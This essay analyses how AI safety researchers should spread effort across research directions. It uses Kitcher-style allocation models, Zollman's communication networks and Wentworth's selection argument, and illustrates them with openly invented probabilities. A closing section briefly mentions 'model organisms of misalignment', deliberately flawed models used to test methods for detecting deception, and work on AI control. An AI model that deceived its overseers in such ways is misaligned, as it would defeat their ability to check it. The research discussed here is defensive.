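Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers and two possible directions, A and B. With n researchers working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and B with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)). The two succeed or fail independently, and success in either would be enough.

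If everyone works on A, the field has a 0.60 chance of success. If 30 people move to B, A's chance falls only to 0.58, because its last 30 researchers were adding very little. B's chance rises from zero to 0.16. The chance that at least one direction succeeds is then 0.58 + 0.16 − (0.58 × 0.16), or about 0.65.

The exact split matters little. The best one is 68 to 32, but an even split still gives 0.63, and moving ten people to B achieves more than half of the possible gain. Someone pessimistic enough about B to replace the 0.2 with 0.02 should still want about seven people on it. A field therefore loses more by leaving a plausible direction empty than by getting the proportions slightly wrong.

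Under the same formulas, a field with fewer than about 36 researchers does best by putting everyone on A. AI safety began with a handful of people, so concentrating on one problem could have been right at first and become a mistake as the field grew.

The answer changes if the field needs both A and B to succeed. For example, it might need one method for giving a model good goals and another for checking that it has them. Putting everyone on A then gives no chance of success, while an even split gives 0.55 × 0.18, or about 0.10, which is the best available even though B is the less promising direction. People who think alignment consists of several separate problems should therefore worry much more about areas nobody is working on than people who think one good method will be enough.

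### When both directions fail together

Spreading people across research directions helps less if the directions are likely to fail for the same reason. For instance, two methods might both assume that a model's internal workings reveal its real goals. The table again covers the case where one success is enough. It keeps each direction's chance of success the same and changes only how likely the two are to fail together.

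| How the directions are related | Everyone on A | 70 on A, 30 on B |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Both need an assumption that is 80% likely to be true | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Both need an assumption that is 60% likely to be true | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Kitcher assumed that at most one method could succeed, which simplifies the algebra but makes dividing the field look especially valuable. In the last row, dividing the field does slight harm, because A will almost certainly succeed without help if the shared assumption is true, and neither can succeed if it is false.

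A field can have many projects but few real alternatives. The effective number of directions, a measure of how concentrated published papers are across research categories, treats any two categories as equally different. But two methods of reading a model's internal activity may be a much weaker hedge than one such method combined with AI control, which doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals.

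In Kitcher's model, researchers are also interchangeable and agree on every method's chances of success. AI safety researchers disagree about those chances, so the model can't settle their argument. But it does show that someone can believe A is the best direction and still want some people to work on B.

### Moving people to the less popular direction

Knowing the best split doesn't make anyone switch directions, but Kitcher suggested that selfishness might help. Suppose each direction has a prize, which goes to a randomly chosen person working on it if it succeeds. As more people work on A, each person's chance of winning its prize falls, and some do better by moving to B. In the example above, 85 people would end up on A and 15 on B, which gives the field a 0.63 chance of at least one success. This is better than everyone choosing the most promising direction, though B still gets too few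 people.

The philosopher Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argued that the rule helps divide researchers efficiently among research programs when a second success adds little to the first. Researchers weigh a program's chance of success against the credit they can expect, so they don't all join the most promising one.

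Kitcher's argument doesn't carry over easily to alignment because it assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer. A theorist who had solved part of alignment might have no way to prove it, and prizes and credit would then go to problems with checkable answers. The priority rule also gives people little reason to check someone else's result, as Romero argued in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). Yet a second check of a company's safety claim can be very useful, even if solving a problem a second time may add little.

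Racing for credit may also lower the quality of work on popular problems. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, models scientists who decide how long to work on a project before publishing, knowing that someone else might publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that these projects will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

Credit doesn't always go to the right person either. Rubin and Schneider (2021, *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*) simulated a community of 100 scientists in which news of a discovery spread through personal contacts. When two people made the same discovery, the better-connected one tended to get the credit. The scientists started out divided between two research programs in the best proportion, but newcomers chose a program partly by where people like themselves had recently received credit,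 and the division quickly got worse. They were studying disadvantaged social groups, but something similar could happen in AI safety if everyone hears about a result from Anthropic and hardly anyone hears about one from an unknown theorist.

Kitcher considered methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. If everyone is using another method, the first person to switch accomplishes almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who switches and brings a group of students along. A funder can do much the same by paying for a team, and so can an organization that hires one, as Resolution did for agent foundations.

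All these models except Hill and Stein's describe a choice between competing routes to a discovery. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) thought that Kitcher's and Strevens's models fit a race to one goal, such as finding the structure of DNA, but that most research has many related goals. They simulated scientists exploring a landscape where each location is an approach and its height is the importance of what scientists can find with it. "Followers", who preferred approaches that others had already tried, did worse than scientists who ignored each other. "Mavericks", who avoided those approaches, did far better than either, and adding some mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

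This is encouraging for people who work on neglected problems, but the simulation assumes that everyone on a topic would judge a finding to be about equally important. AI safety researchers often can't agree on that. Most colleagues may see no use for a maverick's theorem about idealized agents, and then no one will follow.

### Can researchers talk to each other too much?

People who share all their results may also stop exploring too soon. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes the example that the philosopher Kevin Zollman used in 2010 to make this argument. In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential but flawed study in 1954 convinced them that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until the work of Robin Warren and Barry Marshall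 in the 1980s.

In a simple version of Zollman's model, doctors choose between two treatments. Each doctor uses whichever seems better, watches how the patients do, and shares the results with other doctors. If every doctor sees all the results, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If doctors share results with only a few colleagues, some of them will probably keep using the better treatment long enough for the others to learn from it. In Zollman's simulations, groups that communicated less took longer to agree but were more often right.

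MIRI's public loss of confidence in its own research might have had an effect like the ulcer study's. If MIRI failed because of its particular approach, people who concluded that all similar theoretical work would fail gave up too early.

The communication effect is fragile, though. In Zollman's original simulations, the two treatments worked 50 percent and 50.1 percent of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried many other settings. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of communicating less was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent.

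The effect was also very small in a larger community. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, a group that shared everything found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time. A group whose members each talked to only two others found it every time, but took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the group that shared everything.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data and options that are difficult to tell apart. Research on distant alignment problems is arguably like that. But this kind of delay would be very harmful if superintelligence is only a few years away. The model also depends on trials that gradually reveal which option is better, and nobody can yet run such trials on a superintelligence. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor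 cite one in which less connected teams of six reached more advanced technologies, and another in which having fewer connections was generally a disadvantage.

Zollman's broader conclusion, that a field needs a period of disagreement before it settles on an answer, holds up better. Researchers can keep communicating during that period. Rosenstock and colleagues would prefer for some people to keep testing an unpopular approach while reading everyone's results, or for researchers to demand more evidence before they drop an idea. Wu and O'Connor think funders could help by coordinating who works on what, which is another reason to want several funders who talk to each other.

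Wu and O'Connor also recommend requiring industry researchers to share their findings. In a model they describe, a small group reads everybody else's results but doesn't share its own. The others have less evidence, so they explore for longer, and the secretive group benefits from this variety while the others don't. AI companies that follow outside research but withhold their own safety results could gain in the same way.

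### Wentworth's selection argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, John Wentworth argued that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide humanity's survival. He compared them to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't depend on bad faith or pressure to conform. Imagine two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He soon gets modest results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, but not whether it will matter.

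A field can shift a great deal toward easy problems without anyone changing their mind, if people working on hard problems leave more often. Suppose equal numbers of people start on hard and easy problems each year, and that 60 percent of those on hard problems leave each year but only 20 percent of those on easy ones do. Eventually three quarters of the field will be working on easy problems. These rates are made up, but any difference in how often people leave has a similar effect.

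Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside AI companies, where a chief executive who wants both to win the race and to have a safety strategy will choose the expert whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing. He also thinks that researchers who glimpse the hard part of a problem and see nowhere to start quickly find a reason to work on an easier version.

Most contentiously, he blames university groups in the effective altruism movement for recruiting fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would look for people with roughly the skills of a "physics postdoc", with or without the degree, and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

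In one of two later reviews of the post, the reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is correct prioritization. In Kitcher's terms, a problem on which extra people make no difference is a bad place to send them, however important it is, so Alice may have been right to leave. Wentworth partly accepts this, since he wants to recruit people who can make progress. But funders can't tell from a lack of results whether a problem is hopeless or just needs someone with different training.

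The reviewer also repeated a point from the researcher Leo Gao that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. This weakens the charge that alignment is unusually unhealthy. It is less reassuring if a field has little time or if nobody is working on something essential. In the worked example, weak work by A's last 30 researchers barely lowers the field's chance of success, but having nobody work on B lowers it by five percentage points, or to zero if both A and B must succeed.

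The most important objection is that Wentworth assumes his conclusion about which problems matter. He says so openly and links to arguments elsewhere. He also admits that his selection argument would apply equally to a field where the easy problems were the right ones. In that field, people would be leaving dead ends for work that helps. If debate could make advanced AI safer, funders were right to keep supporting Bob.

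The charge against recruitment has the weakest support. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Few fellows in one MATS cohort had doctorates, but that describes their credentials, and Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree. A fair test would give people from different backgrounds the same hard problem and enough time, then have judges who didn't know their backgrounds assess their work.

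The second reviewer found much of the post insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. That is a reason to let a few capable people choose their own questions, which would also benefit the researchers Wentworth favors. The findings on communication also make his proposed separate community look less attractive. Physicists could keep their own venues and standards while still reading other researchers' work.

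### What a field gains by converging

Convergence has benefits that most of these models leave out. Results accumulate more easily when people work on related problems with similar methods. Weisberg and Muldoon describe a group of chemists who made new building blocks for DNA. A second group put them into a strand, and a third studied the strand's electronic properties and stability by computer. The groups could not have built on each other's work if each had been working on a different molecule. Negative results about a method are also more useful to a field when many people use that method, as with Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders.

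Evaluations benefit particularly from uniformity. If one company's model passes 40 percent of its hacking test and another's passes 60 percent of a different test, nobody can tell from those scores which model is more dangerous. A common test lets people compare the models and follow the trend from year to year. It also makes it harder for a company to choose a test that makes its model look good.

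Shared methods also make hiring easier. A nonprofit can hire someone from MATS or an AI company and expect useful work within weeks, while a group with its own mathematics may have to train each new person for a year. A year of training is a serious burden for a group with five employees and two years of funding.

Officials also find it easier to act when experts agree. A civil servant can't work out which of six theories of misalignment is right, but can require a test that researchers in several countries recommend. But experts who agree because they trained together or depend on the same funder are not giving independent opinions, so their agreement deserves less trust.

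When everyone uses a standard test, they also make the same mistakes. Suppose a test has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If five reviewers all rely on that test, the chance that they all miss the model is still 20 percent. If they used five equally good, completely independent tests, the chance would be about 0.03 percent. Real tests are never completely independent, but using a common test to compare models and a few unusual ones to catch what it misses would be better than using either alone. This also suggests that conformity can improve an organization's reputation more reliably than its results, because outsiders can see that it ran the standard test but not what the test missed.

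### Which neglected problems need independence

Agent foundations research mostly needs independence from the field's usual ways of judging work, because a theorist may have nothing to publish for two years. It requires little computing power and would gain little from a standard evaluation or a large engineering staff. Funders could pay a small team for a fixed period and ask for an honest account of failed attempts, so that the next team doesn't repeat them.

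Research that could embarrass AI companies, such as work on whether they should build superintelligence or whether a popular safety test is valid, should not need a company's money or permission to be published. This kind of independence doesn't require working far from the mainstream, since someone who wants to find the weaknesses in a standard test has to know it well.

Other neglected problems need the resources that convergence brings. Researchers studying how AI agents from different companies interact need access to all those agents and an agreed way to record failures. Those studying how chatbots affect their users need company records and money for experiments with people. A common agenda backed by regulators and large funders could do more here than a dozen isolated projects, though researchers would still need the right to publish without the companies' approval.

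Work on model organisms of misalignment would also benefit from sharing. If several groups tested their methods on the same deliberately flawed models, they could find out which method detects deception best. But some groups should keep building new kinds of flawed models, or the field may get very good at detecting only a few flaws.

Research on safety by design may need independence before it needs large resources. A few mathematicians can work out what it would mean to prove that a system is safe, but building such a system could take hundreds of engineers. AI control developed in roughly this order, starting at Redwood and spreading to companies with far more staff and computing power. If funders had insisted on a standard list of safety topics in 2023, control might not have been on it. Now that several organizations work on control, common tests would help them find out how well it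 works.
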